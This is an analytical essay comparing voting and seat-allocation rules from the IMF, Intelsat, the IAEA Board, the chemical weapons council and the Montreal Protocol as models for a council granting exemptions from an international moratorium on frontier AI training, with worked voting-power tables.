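If the ten other states vote separately, the moratorium has 12 members: the United States with 75 votes, China with 15 and the others with one each. The United States alone then decides any request that needs between a simple majority and three-quarters of the votes, and China's 15 votes have no more effect on the outcome than Luxembourg's one vote did.

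If a request needs at least 85 votes, the United States still has to support it, because everybody else has only 25 votes combined. The request also needs the support of either China or all ten small states. The ten can vote in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways. The United States therefore has 1,025 swings, 1,024 with China's support and one without it. China has 1,023, because its vote makes no difference when all ten small states support the request. Each small state has one swing, when the United States and the other nine vote yes and China votes no.

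There are 2,058 swings in total, so the United States has 49.8% of the power, China has 49.7%, and each small state has 0.05%. Together the ten small states have 10% of the votes but about 0.5% of the power. If the treaty required more than 85 votes instead of at least 85, they would have no power.

| Votes needed | United States | China | Each small state | Ten small states together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
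| 51 to 75 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 76 | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 80 | 50.2% | 11.7% | 3.8% | 38.1% |
| 85 | 49.8% | 49.7% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 86 to 90 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 5.0% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 85 moves nearly all of the small states' power to China. At 80, the United States can win without China if any five small states support it, but at 85 it needs all ten. China can then defeat an American request by persuading just one of them to withhold support, while China's own request would need only American support. From 86 to 90, the United States and China each have a veto, and the other ten states' votes can't change the result.

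The ten small states could protect themselves by voting together. In the earlier example with a threshold of 85, they had 20% of the power as a bloc of ten votes, about 40 times what they have separately. But the bloc would have to be unanimous every time, and an applicant or its rival could break it by winning over just one member.

The results also depend heavily on the compute figures. Epoch AI's estimate of where chips have gone puts 72% in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% in other countries. If the other countries were 18 small states with one vote each, and a decision needed 85 of the 100 votes, the United States would have 43% of the power, China 39% and the small states together about 18%. Changing each group's votes by three to eight points would raise the small states' combined power from 0.5% to 18%, and the available data aren't precise enough to rule out vote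 changes of that size.

### Basic votes and square roots

The IMF's remedy, basic votes, would do little here. Suppose the 12 members shared 5.502% of the votes equally and compute determined the rest. The United States would have 71.3% of the votes, China 14.6% and each of the ten small states 1.4%. If approval required two-thirds of the votes, the United States could still approve its own request alone. If it required 85%, every member would have the same power as before, since the United States would still need either China or all ten small states.

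Basic votes would have to make up a much larger share of the total to change this. With 12 members, the United States would keep control of simple-majority decisions unless basic votes exceeded 37.5% of all votes.

Weighting votes by the square root of compute would shrink the gaps more:

√75 ≈ 8.66, √15 ≈ 3.87, √1 = 1

The square roots add up to about 22.53, so the United States would have 38.4% of the votes, China 17.2% and each small state 4.4%. Penrose used square roots to try to equalise the influence of individual citizens. That reason doesn't apply to compute, where the square root only compresses large differences.

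Even so, the United States would have about 70% of the power under a simple majority. It could win with China or with any three small states, while a coalition against it would need China and eight of the ten small states. A two-thirds majority rule would bring power closer to votes, giving the United States 36.5% of the power, China 25.3% and each small state 3.8%. The United States would still have a veto, because the other 11 members together hold less than two-thirds of the votes.

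### The cap at Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that inspired MacAskill's AGI project, instead based votes on use of its system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 and estimated future use from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which inflated the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

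The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. It could settle most questions alone, but a list of 14 important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

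The agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any one governor to 40% of the votes. JAXA's *Article IX* reproduces the rule, which divided votes above the limit equally among the other governors on the board. If the moratorium used this rule, the United States would lose 35 of its 75 votes, and each of the other 11 members would gain about 3.2. China would then have 18.2% of the votes and each small state 4.2%.

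How the excess is shared matters as much as the cap. If members received it in proportion to their compute, China would have 36% of the votes and each small state 2.4%. Under a two-thirds majority rule, the United States and China would each have a veto, and the small states would have no power. The table gives figures under each rule for the United States, China and each small state, in that order.

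| Rule | Share of votes | Power, simple majority | Power, two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 75 / 15 / 1% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| With basic votes | 71.3 / 14.6 / 1.4% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| Square roots | 38.4 / 17.2 / 4.4% | 69.9 / 4.0 / 2.6% | 36.5 / 25.3 / 3.8% |
| 40% cap, excess shared equally | 40 / 18.2 / 4.2% | 69.9 / 4.0 / 2.6% | 36.5 / 25.3 / 3.8% |
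| 40% cap, excess shared by compute | 40 / 36 / 2.4% | 27.9 / 16.9 / 5.5% | 50 / 50 / 0% |

The square-root rule and the equal-sharing cap give slightly different votes but identical power, because the same coalitions win under both.

Intelsat also let smaller members pass a decision that the largest member opposed. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes those supporters held. Under the same rule, any nine members of a 12-member moratorium council could grant an exemption. China and eight small states could approve a Chinese training run even if the United States objected. If the council used the equal-sharing cap and allowed both routes, the United States would have 30.2% of the power, China 23.5% and each small state 4.6%.

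Intelsat shows that a dominant country can agree to give up a majority of the votes. But the United States did so in exchange for early control and a quick agreement, and all sides expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow. Intelsat's members also needed one another to build the ground stations for a satellite service. A country that wanted only to train its own model would have less reason to accept a cap on its share of the votes.

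### Influence without votes

The United States also seems to influence IMF decisions even when the other members could easily outvote it. Loans to individual countries need only a simple majority, yet several studies suggest that American allies get better terms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Strom Thacker gave early evidence of this in *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999). He compared IMF loans to developing countries between 1985 and 1994 with the countries' votes on UN questions that mattered to the United States. Governments that moved towards the American position were more likely to get a loan. This evidence is only suggestive, because a government that changes its foreign policy may also be changing its economic policy, which could make the Fund more willing to lend.

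Randall Stone's *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004) uses monthly data on African countries from 1990 to 2000 to study how the Fund enforces loan conditions. The Fund can suspend payments when a government breaks these conditions. Stone found that the Fund punished countries less strictly when they had influence with rich donors, for example through American aid or a colonial past under France, so the United States was not the only donor that affected enforcement.

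*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, estimated the size of a similar effect. They examined up to 314 loan programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Countries holding a temporary seat on the UN Security Council had about 30% fewer conditions attached to their loans. This design is stronger than a comparison of allies with non-allies because regional groups rotate many of these seats among their members, so a country's turn has little to do with its finances. The researchers attribute the difference to the Fund's main shareholders trading easier terms for support in the Council, though the data on conditions can't show who asked for the easier terms.

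Recent reporting suggests that the United States also influences the Fund's staffing and priorities. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* says the Fund cut back its work on climate and gender under American pressure and gave its second-highest post to Bessent's former chief of staff. It also says the Fund reportedly dropped an economist from consideration for chief economist after he criticised Trump's tariffs. These examples are weaker evidence than the loan studies, because an American has held the second post by custom since the Fund began, and the economist who became chief economist had also criticised the tariffs.

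A cap on votes would leave these kinds of influence in place. The American company in the example promised to keep its model in one guarded data centre and admit foreign inspectors. If it broke those promises, the moratorium's agency would have to stop the run, and Stone's findings suggest that the agency might hesitate if the applicant had powerful allies. Negotiators could reduce this risk by making suspension automatic after a serious breach, so the applicant would need a new vote to continue.

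## Reserved seats on the IAEA Board of Governors

Countries that lead in nuclear technology have reserved seats on the 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but each has only one vote, like every other governor. The IMF, by contrast, gives its richest members more votes. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that governments don't divert it to weapons. Its Board runs the agency between the yearly meetings of the General Conference, where all of the roughly 180 member states can vote.

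### Two ways onto the Board

Article VI of the IAEA's Statute provides two ways onto the Board. Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of uranium and other source materials. It also designates the most advanced member in each of eight world regions that has none of the ten. The number of designated seats therefore depends on where the leaders are:

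designated seats = 10 + (8 − number of regions with at least one of the ten)

The ten leaders come from five regions, so the Board designates 13 members. In 1973, the rule started from nine leaders. *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's (2026) history of the Board's composition, lists that year's designated members as Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Australia, Brazil and South Africa probably got their seats through the regional part of the rule. China has had a designated seat since 1984.

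The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Five seats go to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, and one each to the Far East and to South East Asia and the Pacific. The last two seats rotate among regions of Africa, Asia and the Pacific. Elected members can't serve two terms in a row, but the Board can designate the same state every year. About 167 members have no designated seat, and 11 elected seats come up for election each year. If those members took equal turns, each would serve about two years in every 15.

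### What 13 votes can block

Most Board decisions need a simple majority of the governors who vote yes or no, so abstentions don't count. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* requires a two-thirds majority for a few: the size of the budget, the appointment of the Director General, the reopening of a decision within four months, and changes to the rules themselves. The table assumes that all 35 governors vote.

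| Decision | Votes needed | Can the 22 elected members pass it alone? | Can the 13 designated members block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most decisions | 18 | Yes | No, they need five more votes |
| Budget, Director General, reopening a decision, rule changes | 24 | No, they are two votes short | Yes, with one vote to spare |

According to Mayhew, Belgium said in 1985 that no reform of the Board had any chance unless it preserved the "blocking third".

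The 13 designated members could also block ordinary decisions by boycotting a meeting, because only 22 governors would remain and a quorum is 24. On the 15-seat council in MIRI's book treaty, a walkout could have the opposite effect. But a boycott would also stop any business the absent states wanted done, and the elected members could use the same tactic.

Under these rules, an exemption from a moratorium would be an ordinary decision, and the United States would need 17 other votes. However, a simple majority of the Board can add a category of questions to those that require a two-thirds vote. On a moratorium council with the same rule, a majority that distrusted exemptions could require a two-thirds vote for them before any request arrived, and 12 governments could then block one.

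### Who decides which states are most advanced

The Statute doesn't define "most advanced", and the outgoing Board can designate members by simple majority. The sitting designated members can vote to redesignate themselves. If they all vote together, they need only five elected members to join them for a majority. In 1969 the United States described the states then designated as "11 de facto permanent members".

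Several governments disliked the idea of reserved seats when the agency was being negotiated in the 1950s. Egypt wanted any state that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it, and India compared a Board dominated by industrial countries to colonial rule. Belgium, then one of the main producers of nuclear raw materials, replied that the agency couldn't exist without the producers, who therefore had a right to be represented.

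Later attempts to replace the Board's judgement with a measurement failed. Spain proposed in 1982 to designate the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, using figures the agency had verified. In 1988 a working group tried dividing seats among the regions by each of six factors: number of states, population, nuclear power, research, production of source material and budget contributions. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria but couldn't agree on how much each should count. Mayhew knows of no comparable attempt since.

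A moratorium treaty could copy the clause and reserve seats for the members most advanced in AI, but each measure of advancement would produce a different list. Frontier model development would clearly select the United States and China but offer little basis for choosing the other eight. Compute capacity counted by location would favour hosts such as Malaysia. Chipmaking would favour the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and would also raise the problem of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but isn't a UN member. Research output would probably help Britain and Canada.

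Combining the measures would shift the argument to how much each should count, as happened in the 1990s. Suppose one country scores 80 for compute and 40 for research, and another scores 50 and 90. If both measures count equally, the second country leads 70 to 60. If compute counts for three-quarters, the first leads 70 to 60.

The regional part of the clause would matter more for AI than for nuclear technology, because the AI leaders are probably in fewer regions. If the ten came only from North America, Western Europe and the Far East, the council would designate 15 members. Brazil or South Africa might then hold a reserved seat without a frontier developer.

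A state that the council passed over could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice if the treaty copied Article XVII of the Statute. The Court sided with Liberia in 1960 partly because it could rely on a clear number from shipping registers. There is no equivalent measure of how advanced a state is in AI, so the judges would probably leave more of the choice to the council.

### The enlargement of 1999

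The IAEA's membership has grown much faster than its Board. In 1957 the Board had seats for 23 of 60 members, and today it has 35 seats for about 180. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would create a Board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. The amendment has to meet two conditions before it enters into force, and it hasn't yet met both.

Two-thirds of all members must accept the amendment. The IAEA (2025) counted 68 acceptances in June 2025, when 120 were needed. The Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*) lists two more since then, from Niger and Senegal, which makes 70. The number needed rises as new states join the agency, and was 96 in 2007. According to Mayhew, there were 60 acceptances in 2017. Acceptances have since grown by about one a year, more slowly than the number needed has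 risen since 2007.

The other condition is that the Board and the General Conference each approve, with 90% of the votes cast, a list that puts every member state in one of the eight regions. During the negotiations, Arab states refused to accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace, and the Board has never adopted a list.

As of September 2026, 12 states still belonged to no regional group and therefore couldn't stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan tried for more than 30 years to join one before the Far East group admitted it in 2025. If a moratorium elected its council by region without first assigning every member to one, some non-developer states would have to obey the ban with no prospect of voting on an exemption.

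The Board has also tried giving excluded states a seat without a vote. After the General Conference of 1961 again elected no African state, the Board invited two African countries to take part as non-voting observers, and Ghana and Tunisia accepted. Some governors called this "second-class membership". Countries invited to council debates under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would have much the same status.

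### Australia's submarines and Article 14

Australia has made the request to the IAEA that most resembles an exemption. Under AUKUS, a partnership with the United States and Britain, it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. Australia has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors check that it keeps the promise. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid nuclear propulsion, and the submarines' reactors will run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs.

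Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a state suspend normal safeguards on nuclear material while it uses the material for a permitted military purpose, such as powering a submarine. The state must first agree with the IAEA on, among other things, how long the suspension will last and what the state will report. The agency doesn't approve the military activity itself or see classified details of it. In *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), Australia and its partners say that the material will remain under IAEA monitoring.

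The article requires the agreement of "the Agency" without specifying whether this means the Board or the Director General and his staff. China, which leads the opposition to the plan, argues that the staff have no authority to settle such a matter alone and that all interested member states should take part. According to Mayhew, the opponents' main request is for a special committee of the Board to negotiate a model arrangement for any state without nuclear weapons that wants such submarines.

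The three partners want Australia and the agency's staff to negotiate first, in confidence. They said in *AUKUS partners’ statement to the IAEA Board of Governors, 15 September 2023* (2023) that the Director General would then send the result to the Board for "appropriate action". According to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission in Vienna, the partners reject a standard model because naval programmes differ. The phrase "appropriate action" leaves open the central question of whether the Board would vote to approve the arrangement or just take note of it.

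By March 2026 the Director General had given the Board four reports on the talks (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission in Vienna, 2026). On 11 June Australia told the governors that consultations "remain ongoing" (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission in Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). The same day Britain, speaking for the partners, accused their critics of spreading "false narratives" (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission in Vienna, *Agenda item 7*, 2026). Almost five years after the three governments announced the partnership, the Board had no finished arrangement to vote on.

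China bases its case for a common model partly on precedent, and South Korea may make a second request. South Korea has early plans for nuclear-powered attack submarines, and Rauf (2026) argues that it has a legal duty to report them to the IAEA.

All four governments in the dispute have designated seats, which guarantee that each can argue its case but don't help either side win. If the Board voted on approval and every governor took part, Australia and its partners would have three of the 18 votes they needed, and China would need 17 other governments to vote no with it. Even if all the designated members agreed, they couldn't decide the matter on their own.

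A moratorium council could easily face the same dispute over the American training run. The company would want to protect its methods, so its government would prefer confidential talks with the agency's staff. China would want to see the file before the staff settled the terms. A treaty could prevent some of this by requiring the council's approval for an exemption and specifying what governors can read before they vote. Unlike the IAEA, which can't refuse Australia on the ground that its submarines are a bad idea, a moratorium council would have to judge whether the experiment was worth the risk.

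### The chemical weapons council

The Chemical Weapons Convention also reserves seats for technical leaders, but it divides them by region from the start. Its Executive Council has 41 members with one vote each. Sixteen seats are reserved for the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions: five in the Western group, four in Asia, three each in Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. Each regional group picks its own industrial states, using published data and other regional factors, so the sitting council doesn't choose its successors.

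Decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Fourteen members can block such a decision, so the 16 industrial states could block any of them by acting together. The IAEA's 13 can block decisions by vote on only a short list of questions.

The industrial seats are less secure than the IAEA's designated ones. The Convention gives them to the leading chemical producers only "as a rule", and the conference of all parties votes on the candidates. In November 2023 Russia, which has the largest chemical industry in Eastern Europe, stood for one of the region's seats and lost. If a moratorium used the same wording, a majority could remove the United States or China from the council while the council was considering that country's exemption request.

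### What a guaranteed seat is worth

Reserved seats would let developer states take part permanently without controlling the decisions. American and Chinese engineers could question each other's safety cases at every meeting, and neither government would have to wait 15 years for its turn. Non-developer states would still have most of the votes. No state would gain a second vote by buying more chips, although one near the bottom of the list might buy some to secure a seat. India defended the IAEA's rule on similar grounds in 1969, as a realistic way to combine regional representation with continuous participation by the most advanced states. Both superpowers kept their seats throughout the Cold War.

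But a designated member can lose on a question it considers vital. The Soviet Union opposed the Board enlargement approved in 1970, warning that it would upset a political balance that had been very hard to negotiate. The General Conference approved it by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions. The Soviet Union stayed in the agency, but the dispute was only about the Board's membership.

The United States and China would have much more to lose on a moratorium council than on the IAEA Board. The Board has never had the power to decide whether either of them may build a nuclear weapon, and IAEA safeguards do not cover their arsenals. A moratorium council would decide whether their companies may train the models on which they expect their economic and military strength to depend. Their acceptance of one vote each on the Board is therefore weak evidence that they would accept the same for exemptions.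 Raising the threshold to two-thirds would help the designated members block a rival's request, but the United States would then need 23 other governments to support its own requests.

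## Parity and double majorities under the Montreal Protocol

Parity protects a developer state better than a reserved seat does, because it makes two groups of states equal however many states each contains. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members at first tied votes partly to how much of these chemicals each country used. In 1990 they replaced this with equality between industrial and developing countries. They later had to rule on a very large American exemption, which makes the Protocol the closest precedent for the American training run.

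Under the UN Environment Programme's *The London Amendment (1990)*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years. Roughly 150 of the Protocol's almost 200 parties are in this group today, and the rest are mostly industrial countries.

### Seven seats each

The London amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs developing countries face in giving up the chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Industrial countries finance it in shares based on the UN's scale of contributions. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, gives its initial budget as $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if countries such as China and India joined.

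Donors and recipients disagreed about who should control the money. In 1989 the United States, Britain, Japan and West Germany wanted to use existing aid programmes and institutions instead of a new fund. After accepting a fund, the donors wanted the World Bank heavily involved, while a number of developing countries preferred to have UNEP alone run it. In the end the World Bank and two UN agencies shared the work under an Executive Committee answerable to the Protocol's parties.

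The committee has 14 members, seven from each group, and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes (ten if all 14 members vote) and a majority in each group.

| Developing members in favour | Industrial members in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 11 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, without a majority of industrial members |
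| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, short of two-thirds |

Requiring a majority in each group adds little to the two-thirds rule here. It changes the result only when one group votes seven to nil in favour and the other votes four to three against. Four members of one group can therefore block a decision, whereas under the two-thirds rule alone it would take five members. The equal split of seats matters more, because if the 14 seats followed the groups' sizes, developing countries would have ten or 11 of them and could reach two-thirds alone.

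This makes the two groups equal but leaves individual states far from equal. Industrial countries have about one seat for every seven states, while developing countries have one for every 21. Weighting votes can also produce parity. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), from Forethought, notes that the World Bank's investment insurance agency adjusts votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals.

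*The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a case study of the Fund, calls the committee's equal voting power "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". The precedent is for spending, however, since the committee approves projects and sets guidelines for them but has no power over exemptions. The parties as a whole decide the Fund's budget and each country's contribution, so when a donor loses a committee vote, the dispute is usually about how to spend money it had already agreed to pay.

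### The consumption test of 1987

A double majority can combine two measures instead of two groups. The European Union passes most laws with the support of 55% of its member states, provided they contain 65% of its population. The original Montreal Protocol combined the number of countries with their use of the chemicals. The text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) set two conditions for tightening or otherwise adjusting the limits if the parties couldn't reach consensus:

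votes in favour ≥ 2/3 of the parties present and voting

consumption of the parties in favour ≥ 1/2 of all parties' consumption

The consumption condition gave large users a collective veto. In 1986 the United States and the European Community each used a little under a third of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-damaging chemicals, found in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. Together they could block any adjustment, but neither could block one alone or pass one without the support of many smaller countries.

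A consumption threshold also protected the strictest part of the schedule. Industrial countries had to halve their use of CFCs by mid-1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Under an earlier UNEP draft, parties with half of global consumption could have cancelled this cut. The final text made that harder for large users, since a minority with just over a third of consumption could keep the cut in force.

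A moratorium could copy the 1987 rule by requiring exemptions to be approved by two-thirds of its members, together holding at least half of all compute. Unlike in a system that weighted votes by compute alone, the United States couldn't approve its own training run, because it would need 129 votes in an assembly of 193. But with more than 70% of the world's compute, it would be the only state able to block everybody else's requests by itself. Most large users could tolerate the 1987 rule partly because none of them had half of the total. China would have little reason to accept the same rule for AI.

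### The change of 1990

By March 1990 negotiators had two competing drafts of a new rule, which UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting* reproduces. One kept the consumption test and also required the support of two-thirds of developing countries. The other deleted the consumption test without replacing it. In June the parties adopted a compromise at their meeting in London, under which a decision needs two-thirds of the parties voting, a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

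| Rule | Who could block an adjustment |
|---|---|
| 1987 treaty | More than a third of parties, or parties with more than half of consumption |
| First draft of March 1990 | The same, or more than a third of developing countries |
| Second draft of March 1990 | More than a third of parties |
| Rule adopted in June 1990 | More than a third of parties, or half of either group |

UNEP's report doesn't name the governments behind the two drafts. Both drafts would have helped developing countries, whose low consumption had given them little weight under the old test. Gallagher, who had advised Australia's youth delegation at the London meeting, thinks the change showed the parties' new concern for these countries. China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, had also pressed for the fund, with support from Finland and the Netherlands. It is reasonable to see the voting rule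 as part of the same bargain, although the treaty texts don't prove it.

The large users had good reason to accept because China and India were still outside the Protocol, and growing demand for refrigerators there could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere. Equal status and the prospect of money made joining more attractive. China joined in June 1991, which added $40 million to the Fund, and India followed in 1992.

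Industrial countries also kept a veto as a group under the new rule, and each could still refuse to be bound by limits on new chemicals. An adjustment binds every party, including those that opposed it, six months after the official notice, but it can only change the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

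The consumption test would also soon have worked against the countries it protected. The original text didn't tie it to a base year, so a country's weight would have fallen as it complied. The current *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required industrial countries to end CFC consumption by 1996, apart from essential uses, and gave developing countries until 2010. For those 14 years, developing countries would have accounted for nearly all remaining legal consumption, and so for nearly all the weight in the test. Weighting votes by frontier training would create the same problem in a moratorium, because the votes would shift to states still training under exemptions.

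### Exemptions in the ozone treaty

The double majority of 1990 applies to adjustments, decisions about the Fund, and one kind of relief. A developing country that can't meet its limits because money or technology hasn't arrived can notify the secretariat, and the parties then decide by double majority what to do. Until they decide, they can't start non-compliance proceedings against the country. This rule protects the poorer applicant, but a moratorium that copied it for exemptions would let the American company begin training before anyone had ruled on its request, which would make the later vote almost pointless.

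The Protocol lets "the Parties" grant ordinary exemptions for uses they agree are essential, but it doesn't specify a voting rule. The general rules for their meetings require a two-thirds majority of those voting on matters of substance. Under these rules, developing countries now have enough votes to grant or refuse an exemption without the support of any industrial country. In practice, the parties have worked by consensus, so the applicant and its opponents have both had to agree.

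Negotiators wrote one exemption into the treaty itself for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new CFC plants. This gave the Soviet Union what it needed without a vote by the other parties. A country could add the output of factories already under construction in September 1987 to its baseline, if national legislation had provided for them before that year. The factories had to be finished by the end of 1990, and the country's consumption could not exceed half a kilogram per person.

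The 1990 drafts also included a ceiling on exemptions. One bracketed proposal would have limited any party's exempt use of halons, the chemicals used in fire extinguishers, to 5% of its 1986 level. The current text has no such ceiling, so the size of an exemption depends on what the parties agree to.

### The American request for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The parties added it to the Protocol in 1992. Industrial countries had to cut their production and imports to 30% of the 1991 level by 2003 and to zero by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved.

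The parties had adopted criteria for critical uses in 1997. The applicant must determine that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and that no technically and economically feasible alternative is available. It must also have reduced its use and emissions as far as is feasible, have too little in existing stocks, and be working on alternatives. Similar criteria would suit the American training run quite well. The company would have to show that it couldn't answer its question with a smaller run or an existing model, and that it was funding research that needs less compute. The market disruption test would be a poor fit, because nearly every developer could claim that a refusal would cost it money.

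A government sends its request to the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, whose specialists include people from government, universities and industry. The committee examines each crop and region separately. It can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, and the parties then decide.

In early 2003 the United States asked for about 9,900 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, or 39% of its 1991 level, and for 37% in 2006. This would have let it use more after the phase-out date than the 30% limit allowed before it. The European Union objected to exemptions above 30%, and the parties couldn't agree when they met in Nairobi that November, so they called the Protocol's first extraordinary meeting. The parties can call such a meeting by their own decision, or any one party can request it if a third of the others support the request within six months.

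At the extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004, the parties gave the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, about 90% of its request. Only 7,659 tonnes, exactly 30% of the 1991 level, could come from new production or imports, and the rest had to come from stocks. The American government could tell its farmers that they would get most of what they wanted, and the European Union could say that new supplies hadn't risen above the old limit. The exemption lasted one year, so the United States had to return with new evidence for each later season. Eleven countries received exemptions at the meeting, and the American share was about two-thirds of the total.

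That November, the parties added roughly 600 tonnes for 2005, which brought the American total to 37% of the 1991 level. The amounts fell steadily after that.

| Year | Exemption for the United States, tonnes | Share of 1991 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 9,550 | 37% |
| 2006 | about 8,080 | 32% |
| 2008 | about 5,360 | 21% |
| 2010 | about 3,230 | 13% |
| 2012 | about 1,020 | 4% |
| 2014 | about 440 | 1.7% |
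| 2016 | about 235 | 0.9% |

The United States hasn't had a critical-use exemption since 2016. One reading of this record is that the parties gave a powerful applicant nearly everything it asked for in the first year, when a refusal would have hurt it most. Another is that the United States had to accept conditions, a technical review and a new request every year, because the limit would have been zero without the parties' agreement. Annual review probably helped to reduce the amounts, though better alternatives would have reduced them anyway, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

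A different exemption for the same gas has lasted much longer. The treaty doesn't count methyl bromide used to treat goods for pests in quarantine or before export, so this use needs no approval and has no ceiling. It still amounts to around 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide. The comparison isn't exact, because good substitutes are scarcer in quarantine, but it is a reason not to exempt broad classes of models from a moratorium. If a moratorium exempted all medical models, nobody would vote on them and nobody would have to show each year that they still needed the exemption.

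The conditions were also hard to enforce inside the United States. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency, arguing that the agency's rule for 2005 allowed more production and use than the parties' decision did. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the challenge, holding that such decisions were international commitments that American courts could not enforce unless Congress had made them law. An exemption for the American training run might face the same obstacle. If the company broke its promise to keep the model in one data centre, other governments could complain to the US government, but an American court might be unable to enforce the promise. A moratorium could require each member to put exemption conditions into domestic law before a run begins.

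The generosity the parties showed with methyl bromide in the first year would also be much riskier for training runs. An extra tonne of methyl bromide does a little more damage to the ozone layer, and the parties can reduce the amount the following year, but they couldn't take back a frontier model once it was stolen.

### A developer group of two

If the moratorium adopted the Montreal rule for exemptions, with developer states in one group and non-developer states in the other, an exemption would need two-thirds of all members and a majority of each group. The result would depend heavily on which states count as developers. On the strict reading, only the United States and China do, so a majority of their group would require both, and each could veto the other's requests and everyone else's.

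A looser definition might also add France, Britain and Canada to the group. Three votes would then be a majority of five, so the United States could get an exemption without China's support, and the three added states could approve one that the United States and China both opposed. The table assumes that every developer state votes.

| Developer states | Votes needed in the group | Can China alone block? | Can the United States and China together block? |
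|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | No | No |

Negotiators would therefore fight as hard over the definition of a developer state as over the voting rule. China would want the group limited to itself and the United States. The United States might prefer a larger group that included its allies, although it would then lose its own veto. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because dozens of industrial countries shared their group's veto and had a common interest as the Fund's donors, whereas a group of two rivals has no common position for a majority to express.

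The treaty would also need a rule for countries that change groups. Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country could lose its ten-year delay if it used too much of the chemicals, so it had a reason to limit its use. In a moratorium, joining the developer group would bring more voting power, so a state that expected the treaty might hurry to train a frontier model. Negotiators could remove this incentive by naming the members of each group when they signed.

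The main benefit for non-developer states is that the two powers couldn't simply exchange favours, as they could under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues. With 193 members, the two powers would need votes from 127 of the 191 non-developer states to reach two-thirds. A majority of that group is only 96, so the two-thirds condition protects non-developer states more than the group majority written for them. If the treaty kept only the group majorities, the two powers would need 31 fewer non-developer votes. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI also has a double test, but its second group consists of the nine founders, so the rest of the world gets no similar protection.

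The protection also depends on who joins. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO. On the strict definition, all 31 non-developer states would be American allies. China's request would need American consent and the votes of 20 of those allies. An American request would need China's consent and the same number of allied votes, which Washington could get much more easily. Nigeria or Indonesia would have no say on either request, because a double majority gives equal weight only to the groups inside a treaty.

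Finke focuses mainly on how such an agreement would end. He suggests that a new organisation draw up the conditions for raising the compute limit, and that the parties then have to agree to them. Raising the limit is more like the decisions the Montreal double majority governs than granting an exemption is, because a higher limit would apply to everyone. A treaty could sensibly use the double majority for the general limit and a different rule for individual runs.

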